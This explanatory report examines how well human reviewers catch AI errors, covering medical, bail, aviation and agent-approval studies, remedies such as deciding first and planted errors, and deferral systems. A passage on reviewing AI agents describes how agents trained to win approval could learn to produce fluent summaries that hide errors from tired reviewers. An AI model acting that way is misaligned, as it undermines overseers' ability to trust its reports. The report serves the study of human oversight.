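| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected Herzberg, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised the danger, then held back for a second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up from her phone |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alarm |

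The alarm left the operator 0.2 seconds, which was too little time for anyone to do anything useful. But she had been watching a television show on her phone instead of the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor supervision and for doing too little about operators' complacency. A few months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. This left one person to spend hours watching a car that usually drove well, and people's attention fades during that kind of task. Managers could watch recordings of the operators but rarely did.

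### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Millions of people now do a more routine version of this review when they use AI agents that write code or operate a computer. These agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of these requests.

That approval rate may partly reflect rubber-stamping, but it doesn't show the catch rate, which is the share of harmful requests that users reject. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and the user approves 930. The 70 rejections might include all 20 harmful requests or none, so the catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. A perfect reviewer in this example would approve 98% of requests. To measure the catch rate, somebody has to audit a sample of requests or plant some harmful ones.

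Many users stop reviewing individual requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when to step in, or they may have been giving it harder work. Like approval rates, interruption rates don't show how many harmful actions went ahead.

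### Conditions that helped and conditions that didn't

| Reviewer | Time available | What they could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny call workers | Enough to look up records | The call and the family's full records | Caught most scores that were much too low and 43% of wrong "mandatory" labels |
| Bail judges, mid-Atlantic city | A written report and a hearing of under five minutes | Some facts that the score left out | 90% did worse than the algorithm |
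| West Point cadets | 7 or 10 seconds | A clear view of the aircraft | Switched to wrong advice 8% of the time |
| Patriot crew | About one minute | Very little | Fired on a friendly plane |
| Uber operator | 5.6 seconds from detection, 0.2 from the alarm | The road ahead | Was looking at a phone |

The call workers and the cadets both had a source of information that the AI's error hadn't affected, and enough skill to read it. The Uber operator also had such a source but wasn't looking at it. Time alone doesn't explain these results, because the cadets did fairly well with a few seconds, while the Patriot crew had a minute but could do nothing useful with it.

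Extra facts aren't enough either. The bail judges had facts that the algorithm lacked, but most judges used them badly. One possible reason is that a judge has to predict what someone will do months later, whereas a cadet only has to recognise a wing. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people are generally worse than statistical models at such forecasts. The call workers were also forecasting, yet they coped with the faulty scores, perhaps because the fault had left a visible mismatch between the score and the records.

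The freedom to override seems to matter less than organisations assume. Judges could reject a recommendation for any reason, and most made worse decisions when they did. Call workers needed a supervisor's permission to drop a call labelled "mandatory", yet they rejected more of the wrong labels than the right ones.

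## Changing the review step so that more errors are caught

An organisation whose reviewers miss too many AI errors can change the review step without replacing the reviewers or the AI. It can control what reviewers see and when they see it, test them with known errors, or give them practice without the AI. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from short experiments, and each remedy addresses only some of the reasons reviewers let errors through.

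### Deciding first

The simplest change is to have the reviewer record a decision before seeing the AI's. The radiologist with the 7 mm nodule would write "repeat scan" and only then see the 2% score. This makes the reviewer look at the evidence and form a judgment, and it makes any disagreement with the AI obvious. Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick, habitual thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

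*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing as a remedy for over-reliance on AI. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In some rounds people had no AI, and in others they saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the forcing rounds, they either decided before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

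| Arrangement | Right ingredient when AI was wrong | When AI was right (calculated) | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| AI with explanation | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| AI with forcing | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the rate at which people caught the AI's errors, but they still did much worse on the meals it got wrong than they did without the AI. They also seem to have rejected more of its good advice, which would explain why the overall scores hardly differ. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 75%.

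Results for deciding first did not differ significantly from those for waiting or clicking, so it's unclear whether recording an answer matters in itself. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted their version, the fewer errors they tended to catch, so a hospital that lets staff choose the review software they prefer could catch fewer errors.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether doctors do better when they see an AI's analysis before or after deciding on a case themselves. They gave 70 US doctors the same written cases that Goh and colleagues had used, and instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who decided first scored 75% before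 seeing it and 82% afterwards.

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Deciding before seeing the AI took about a minute and a half longer per case among doctors who followed the instructions. The trial by Everett and colleagues included no planted errors, so it measures how much doctors gained from mostly good advice, not how often they caught bad advice.

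It did reveal a problem specific to chatbots. Doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was told to ignore them, yet in a sample of these cases its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A list that repeats the doctor's diagnoses isn't much of a second opinion, and a hospital could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI has produced its own.

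The heart-sound experiment is no more encouraging. Schlicker and colleagues found that people who decided first caught a smaller share of errors, though that may also have been chance. Deciding first can protect a correct judgment from bad advice, but it offers no such protection to a radiologist who would have missed the cancer anyway. It may also make people cling to wrong answers when the AI is right.

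A hospital that records its radiologists' decisions before and after they see the AI's recommendation can measure how well they do unassisted and how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. That may be reason enough to collect both decisions on a sample of cases, even if doing so doesn't catch more errors.

### Warning signals

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation applies the same check to every recommendation. A warning signal directs their attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong, which could help even a reviewer who would have made the same mistake as the AI.

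*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this on 72 doctors with AI training. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

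Doctors with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's 2025 trial, flawed advice had lowered doctors' scores by 14 points, so the signals might recover about half of that loss, although the two trials used different doctors and a different version of ChatGPT. The interval ranges from a trivial benefit to recovery of nearly the whole loss. Because the same group received both signals, the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

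A red light was also unusually likely to be right in this trial, because half the cases contained an error. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If the AI is wrong in 500 of 1,000 cases, 400 of the 450 red lights (89%) are justified. If it is wrong in 50, only 40 of the 135 red lights (30%) are justified. Doctors who see many false alarms may learn to ignore red lights.

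### Checkers that fail differently

The traffic light depends on the other models catching ChatGPT's errors. Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 wrong recommendations, and each of three checking models mistakenly approves 20 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three approve about one of the 100 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). If they make the same mistakes, all three approve the same 20, and the doctor sees a green light on 20 wrong recommendations, which is probably worse than having no light.

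Using models from different companies should help, but the companies may have trained them on much of the same text, and a misleading detail in a case can cause errors in all of them. An average can also hide useful disagreement. Ratings of 90%, 90% and 30% average 70%, which might not turn the light red, although the 30% may come from the only model that detected the error. A hospital could show the lowest rating as well, though this would cause more false alarms.

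A warning based on the AI's own confidence is weaker still, because that confidence may be high even when the AI has misread the case. One of the plain designs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment displayed the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low. People did not get significantly more answers right with this design than with the explanation alone.

The same principle applies to human checkers. In some screening programmes, two readers assess each image and a third settles disagreements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, notes that when one of the two readers is an AI, this arrangement can correct its error only if the human reader hasn't made the same one. Otherwise the two agree and the third reader never sees the image. The study suggests matching the AI's alarm threshold to the human reader,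 for example by pairing a very sensitive AI with a doctor who seldom reports disease.

There is some evidence that people spot an AI's errors more easily than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked first readings of mammograms by either an AI or another radiologist. The odds that they overturned a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The researchers hid who made the first reading in about half the cases, so distrust of AI may not be the whole explanation. The AI's mistakes may have looked stranger. Even so, the final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first, and more women would have been recalled for tests.

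### Explanations

An explanation should help the reviewer check the AI's reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI missed the ingredient that mattered, people could have noticed by comparing the list with the photograph, but they found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't examine what it contains.

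Radiologists used explanations better, although how much better is uncertain. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from CT or MRI images and a short description. One group had no AI. The other groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis, its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

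| Format | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points, not significant | 63–80% (first on the list) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Radiologists shown five diagnoses usually accepted the first one when it was wrong, even though the right answer was further down the list in three of the 20 cases. The order of the diagnoses seems to have mattered more than the presence of alternatives, which are supposed to keep a doctor's mind open.

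Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps doctors find and correct errors. The last column gives little support for that, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. However, that analysis left out the cases where the format could matter most, and the reasoning still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors.

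An explanation is most useful when the reviewer can check it against something other than the AI. If the AI says that a nodule has smooth edges, a radiologist can look at the scan, and if it says that the nodule is unchanged since 2024, they can compare the scan with an earlier one. They have no similar way to check a statement like "the overall pattern suggests a benign nodule". Checking takes time, and if a hospital pays for explanations but doesn't give reviewers that time, the explanations may only persuade them to accept the AI's recommendations without helping them catch errors.

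### Planted errors

Planting errors, as Margondai and colleagues recommend, can show an organisation how many errors its reviewers are missing, which none of these other remedies can do. Airport security has the best-known version, called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. The airport can then record how often each screener detects the images. The images also give screeners more targets to find, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare ones.

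Banks have begun to consider the same technique for AI. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends using it occasionally and sharing the anonymous results with the team. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, since high confidence with a low catch rate is a sign of complacency.

Suppose a hospital plants 100 errors and its radiologists catch 70. The estimated catch rate c is 70%, and with n planted errors an approximate 95% confidence interval is

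c ± 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n)

The estimated catch rate is 70%, plus or minus 9 points. Halving that margin would take 400 planted errors. Individual scores are far less certain. If ten radiologists each saw ten of the errors, one who caught seven could plausibly have a true catch rate from about 40% to 89%, so the hospital shouldn't rank its staff on this test.

If the hospital's AI is wrong 5% of the time and radiologists catch 61% of its errors, review reduces total errors only if they wrongly override fewer than 3.2% of its correct recommendations. At a catch rate of 79%, the limit is 4.2%. The hospital can't learn from the planted errors whether its radiologists are below the limit, because a radiologist who rejected every recommendation would catch all 100.

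The interval accounts only for chance variation. A larger problem is that planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of simple slips but only 31% of errors that required applying a definition. If 80 of 100 planted errors were slips and 20 required the definition, those participants would catch about 72. If the proportions were reversed among the AI's real errors, they would catch about 41 in 100, but the hospital would still report a catch rate of 72%.

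Reusing mistakes that the AI has actually made makes the test more realistic. But the hospital can reuse only the mistakes that somebody eventually found, so the test may never include the ones that are hardest to spot.

Planting errors also changes the share of errors that reviewers catch, which is what it is meant to measure. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and the hospital adds 50 cases with planted errors. Errors then make up 5.7% of the workload, up from 1%, and reviewers who see errors more often should catch a larger share of them. This helps patients during the test, but the measured rate won't hold after the test ends. Reviewers may also become suspicious enough to reject more correct recommendations. The hospital must have a reliable way to withdraw every planted error before it reaches a patient's record.

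### Keeping reviewers in practice

The remedies so far depend on the reviewer still being able to do the task. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes this ability. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument: the more a system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. By this argument, a better AI makes fewer errors, but its reviewers become worse at finding those that remain.

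The best-known medical evidence on deskilling is a Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. After doctors began using AI, their detection rate in colonoscopies done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors had 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

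However, the total number of procedures also rose over the same period, from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), says the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

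The results of the AI-assisted colonoscopies are another reason for caution. Doctors found growths in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. If the AI helps as much as earlier trials found, detection with it should have risen, so a change in patients or working conditions may explain part of the fall. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors' unassisted work had already got worse.

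*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

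| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was significant. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days while the researchers measured their unassisted work on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone, which would not help a hospital that intends to keep its AI. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did very few procedures in the last phase.

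AI might even help people acquire skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six doctors and reported that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but six doctors are too few to settle the matter.

The Polish study suggests that regular practice without the AI, the obvious remedy, may not be enough. Its centres switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors were already doing nearly half their colonoscopies unaided (648 of 1,382) when their detection rate fell. If the AI did cause the fall, practice alone didn't prevent it. Unaided work may need feedback as well, such as a second doctor checking for what the first one missed.

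### Reviewing AI agents

AI agents make the reviewer's job harder, because the reviewer has to follow a long series of actions as well as judge a result. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this work wears down the attention and skill it requires. They also describe how training could make the problem worse. If developers train agents to win approval, and tired reviewers approve anything fluent, the agents will learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries in which errors are harder to notice.

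Their proposals combine remedies from this section with changes to the job itself:

- **Before approval:** reviewers record their own view first, and answer questions such as what evidence would change their mind. The agent stops for explicit approval before consequential steps, and shows related actions together instead of asking about each one.
- **During the work:** the organisation plants errors, and tracks whether reviewers approve faster, disagree less or stop asking for information.
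- **Over months:** reviewers do the underlying task without AI, rotate between jobs and take enforced breaks.
- **In the organisation:** reviewers have the expertise to judge the work, don't benefit from approving it, and have no targets for volume.

An advantage of breaks, rotation and planted errors is that they don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. Tracking approval speed and disagreement rates gives results that are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who approves faster and disagrees less may have stopped paying attention, or the agent may have improved.

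Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers might then try to improve their numbers, for example by leaving a request open longer without reading it. Thorough checking can also take more time than the AI saves. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours verifying.

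The proposals draw on research into automation and psychology, but nobody has tested them together on people supervising agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on human oversight is either theory or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. An organisation that adopts the proposals would have to measure its catch rate before and after to find out whether they help.

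## Dividing cases between AI and people

If human reviewers do little to improve an AI's decisions, an organisation can switch to deferral, in which the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. The results depend mostly on how the system chooses which cases to pass on.

### Chow's rule

Under Chow's rule, the oldest method, the system estimates the probability that its best answer is wrong and multiplies it by the loss assigned to an error. It decides the case only if the result is lower than the loss assigned to referring the case to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, trace the idea to Chow, who studied how a classifier's error rate changes as it declines more cases.

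If some errors are worse than others, the rule produces two cut-offs. Suppose a radiologist's reading counts as a loss of 1 unit, an unnecessary work-up as 10 and a missed cancer as 100. If the network estimates the probability of cancer as p, the expected loss is 100p from clearing the patient and 10(1 − p) from ordering a work-up. The network should therefore clear patients below 1%, order a work-up above 90%, and send everyone else to the radiologist. The 7 mm cancer that the network scored at 2% would go to the radiologist, but if the score had been 0.5%, the patient would have been cleared without anyone reading the scan.

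### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same price for every referral, which makes sense only if the person is equally good at every kind of case. Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which the system also estimates where the person is strong. If all errors cost the same and the person's time is free, the best policy is to defer whenever

P(person is right | case) ≥ P(AI's best answer is right | case)

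They give the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, paired with a doctor who is even worse. The model should decide those cases despite its uncertainty. The table extends the example with invented figures for three kinds of mole and a version of Chow's rule that refers a case to the doctor whenever the AI's confidence is below 90%.

| Kind of mole | AI right | Doctor right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
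|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented | 95% | 90% | AI decides | AI decides |
| Without pigment | 70% | 60% | Doctor decides | AI decides |
| Under a nail | 92% | 98% | AI decides | Doctor decides |

With 100 patients of each kind, the AI alone would make 43 errors. Chow's rule, which refers cases based only on the AI's uncertainty, would raise that to 53, while learning to defer would lower it to 37.

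*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train such a system by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. During training, the model learns to raise its scores for the correct label and, on cases that the expert got right, for "defer". In use, it gives whichever answer has the highest score.

The training data must include both the expert's decision and the correct answer for the same cases, and *Who Should Predict?* (2023) points out that this data is expensive to collect. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, because people tend to make similar mistakes. That might work for radiologists who miss the same faint growths, but it looks less promising for bail judges, who often disagree about similar defendants.

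### How deferral fails

Nobody checks the cases that the AI keeps, so its confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025) call this property metacognitive sensitivity in *Beyond Accuracy*. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect.

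An AI's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help decide which cases to refer to a person. This happens, for example, if the AI is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every case.

Li and Steyvers derived a formula for the combined accuracy of a person and an AI when the person decides cases below the best confidence cut-off and the AI decides cases above it. The table applies this formula to a person who is right 80% of the time on every kind of case.

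| | Accuracy alone | Metacognitive sensitivity | Cases left to the person | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI A | 80% | 90% | 31% | 90% |
| AI B | 85% | 60% | 14% | 85% |

A hospital that chose the more accurate AI would end up with the worse system. The formula assumes that the person does equally well on the cases the AI gets wrong, so the gain would be smaller if both found the same cases hard. Li and Steyvers also ran an experiment in which 110 people picked out the most common colour among moving dots. People did better when the AI's confidence was more informative, but they saw the AI's answers as advice, so the experiment did not directly test deferral.

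A change in the mix of cases can make the cut-offs wrong. Suppose developers calibrated a network on patients among whom 5% of nodules were cancer, and a hospital uses it in a clinic where 15% are. If the nodules look the same as before, the odds of cancer are about 3.4 times higher than each score implies. A nodule scored at 0.5% then has a true risk of about 1.7%. That is above the 1% cut-off, so the nodule should go to the radiologist, but the network clears it.

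The reviewer's accuracy can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning, so they raised more false alarms. A system trained on their average performance would send them too many cases in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues built a version that also considers whether the expert's recent decisions were right. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer on three tasks, but the experts were simulated. It needs feedback on the expert's decisions, and the researchers tested it with late, wrong and missing feedback, also only in simulation.

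### A kidney system that defers when it has too little data

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that defers a case when it has too few similar past cases to choose safely. The paper concerns kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, nearly 30% of which were not transplanted in 2023. The organisations that place these kidneys normally offer them to patients in a fixed order of priority. A kidney deteriorates while the offers continue, so an organisation sometimes skips higher-priority patients to place it faster.

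The system recommends whether to keep a kidney in sequence. It estimates p, the probability that someone accepts the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping a kidney in sequence when nobody will accept it early has a cost of 1, because the kidney may go to waste. Taking a kidney out of sequence when someone would have accepted it early has a cost of β, because patients lose their turn for nothing. The expected costs are:

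in sequence: 1 − p

out of sequence: βp

These are equal when p = 1/(1 + β). Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5, which treats a possibly wasted kidney as twice as bad as an unnecessary departure from the queue. This makes the threshold 2/3, so kidneys with a higher p should stay in sequence.

The system has to estimate p from past kidneys. It sorts them with explicit rules based on facts such as the donor's kidney function and the amount of scarring, then counts how many kidneys under each rule found a taker early. If s of n kidneys did, and q = s/n, the 99% Wilson interval for the true rate is

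[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 2.576

The rule acts only if this whole interval is on one side of 2/3.

| Past kidneys accepted early | Rate | 99% interval | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 150 | 53% | 0.43 to 0.63 | Recommends going out of sequence |
| 16 of 30 | 53% | 0.31 to 0.74 | Abstains |

The rates are the same, but with only 30 kidneys the true rate could plausibly be above 2/3, in which case the kidney should stay in sequence.

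A narrow interval means that the rate for a group of kidneys is estimated precisely, but the recommendation can still be wrong for most of them. When 80 of 150 kidneys find a taker early, going out of sequence has an expected loss of 0.27 and staying in sequence has an expected loss of 0.47. The rule therefore recommends going out of sequence, even though 53% of those kidneys would have found a taker early anyway.

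The full system uses two sets of rules, one from a single decision tree and one from a large collection of trees. It acts if both sets agree, or if one reaches a decision and the other abstains. It defers if both abstain or if they contradict each other. Pollack and colleagues tested it on 21,574 kidneys from past cases and compared it with XGBoost, a learned model that is harder to interpret.

| Result from the rules | Kidneys | Rules right | Learned model right |
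|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets agreed | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the single tree decided | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the other set decided | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Deferred | 1,393 | – | 70.4% |

The rules decided 93.5% of the kidneys, and the system's average decision cost was 9.1% higher than the learned model's. Most of the increase came from kidneys that only one set of rules could decide. The learned model also did worse on these kidneys than on the deferred ones, so the system may be deferring the wrong cases. Deferring these kidneys too would raise the deferred share from 6.5% to about 21%.

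The study was retrospective, and the learned model rather than staff made the decisions on deferred kidneys. It therefore doesn't show how well staff would handle those cases, or whether the whole arrangement would work with them. It also measures success against what happened in the past, when doctors may have turned down usable kidneys. Some of the rules may already be out of date. One applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so it doesn't cover new ones.

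The design lets people review the rules instead of every decision. Pollack and colleagues tried this by having an AI agent compare 113 rules with medical research. It suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, which recent studies suggest need not shorten the life of the transplant. The researchers describe the audit as exploratory and say it needs a fuller clinical review.

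### Why radiologists might do better without the AI's advice

The kidney system does not settle whether the person who receives a deferred case should see the AI's estimate. Agarwal and colleagues studied this question by having 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. A panel of five experienced specialists provided the correct answers.

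The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought their estimates 4% closer to the panel's verdict. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions. Those predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

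To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the radiologists' estimates:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before seeing it)

Someone who combined the information correctly would count only what the AI added to their own knowledge, and would give full weight to both that evidence (b = 1) and their own assessment (d = 1). The radiologists' estimated weights were b = 0.26 and d = 0.87. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 20%, and independent evidence from the AI multiplies the odds by ten. The correct new estimate is 71%, but the radiologists' weights give only 35%.

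Giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its value, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that this mistake alone can't make decisions worse than having no AI. The harm came from radiologists also counting the same evidence twice, since their judgment and the AI's were both based on the same image. Suppose 10% of X-rays show a certain abnormality and the AI's prediction for one of them is 30%. Someone who hasn't seen the image should become more suspicious, but a radiologist who has examined it and estimated 60% should probably lower that estimate. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates after seeing AI predictions between 20% and 60%, when combining the two judgments correctly would have lowered them.

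Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to assign each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's reading. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case alone. At much higher costs, radiologists would take about half the cases and would read most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. Showing them the prediction saved no time, so it was worth doing only where it made them more accurate.

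They favour this division only as long as radiologists keep making these mistakes. If training could correct them, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The calculation also covers only one abnormality at a time and assumes that radiologists would perform as they did in the experiment. They might behave differently if they knew that the AI had kept the easy cases. Dividing the work does fit the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task.

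### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest trial of this kind of arrangement used a milder form, in which the AI cleared nobody on its own. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

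Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists turned these marks on only after examining the images without them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening, either before the next one or within two years.

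| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that the new procedure was within this limit, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

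The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference of 11, while screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Because women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Many of the extra cancers were therefore probably ones that standard screening would have found later, or that might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most were small invasive cancers, and none of the increase was in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Earlier detection is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the gain, but confirming it would require results from later screening rounds.

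### Why it worked

The AI's score was a very good guide to which women needed a second reader. The figures below are from an interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
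| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | about 5,080 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of women with the highest AI scores had 85% of the cancers found. Removing the second reader for everyone else saved nearly 37,000 readings, and that reader would have had few cancers left to find. One radiologist still had a chance to catch any cancer the AI scored low.

Radiologists in the trial also rejected many of the AI's alarms. They were told to call back any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they called back only 39% of that group.

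Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score to bias them deliberately. They expected radiologists to require less evidence to call back a woman they knew was at high risk, and more for one they knew was at low risk. Both shifts are sensible if the score is accurate. Showing the score could also counteract the tendency to miss rare targets, because cancer is not rare among mammograms with a score of 10. But the trial had no group of radiologists who worked without the score, so it can't separate the effect of seeing the score from the effects of the marks and the second reader.

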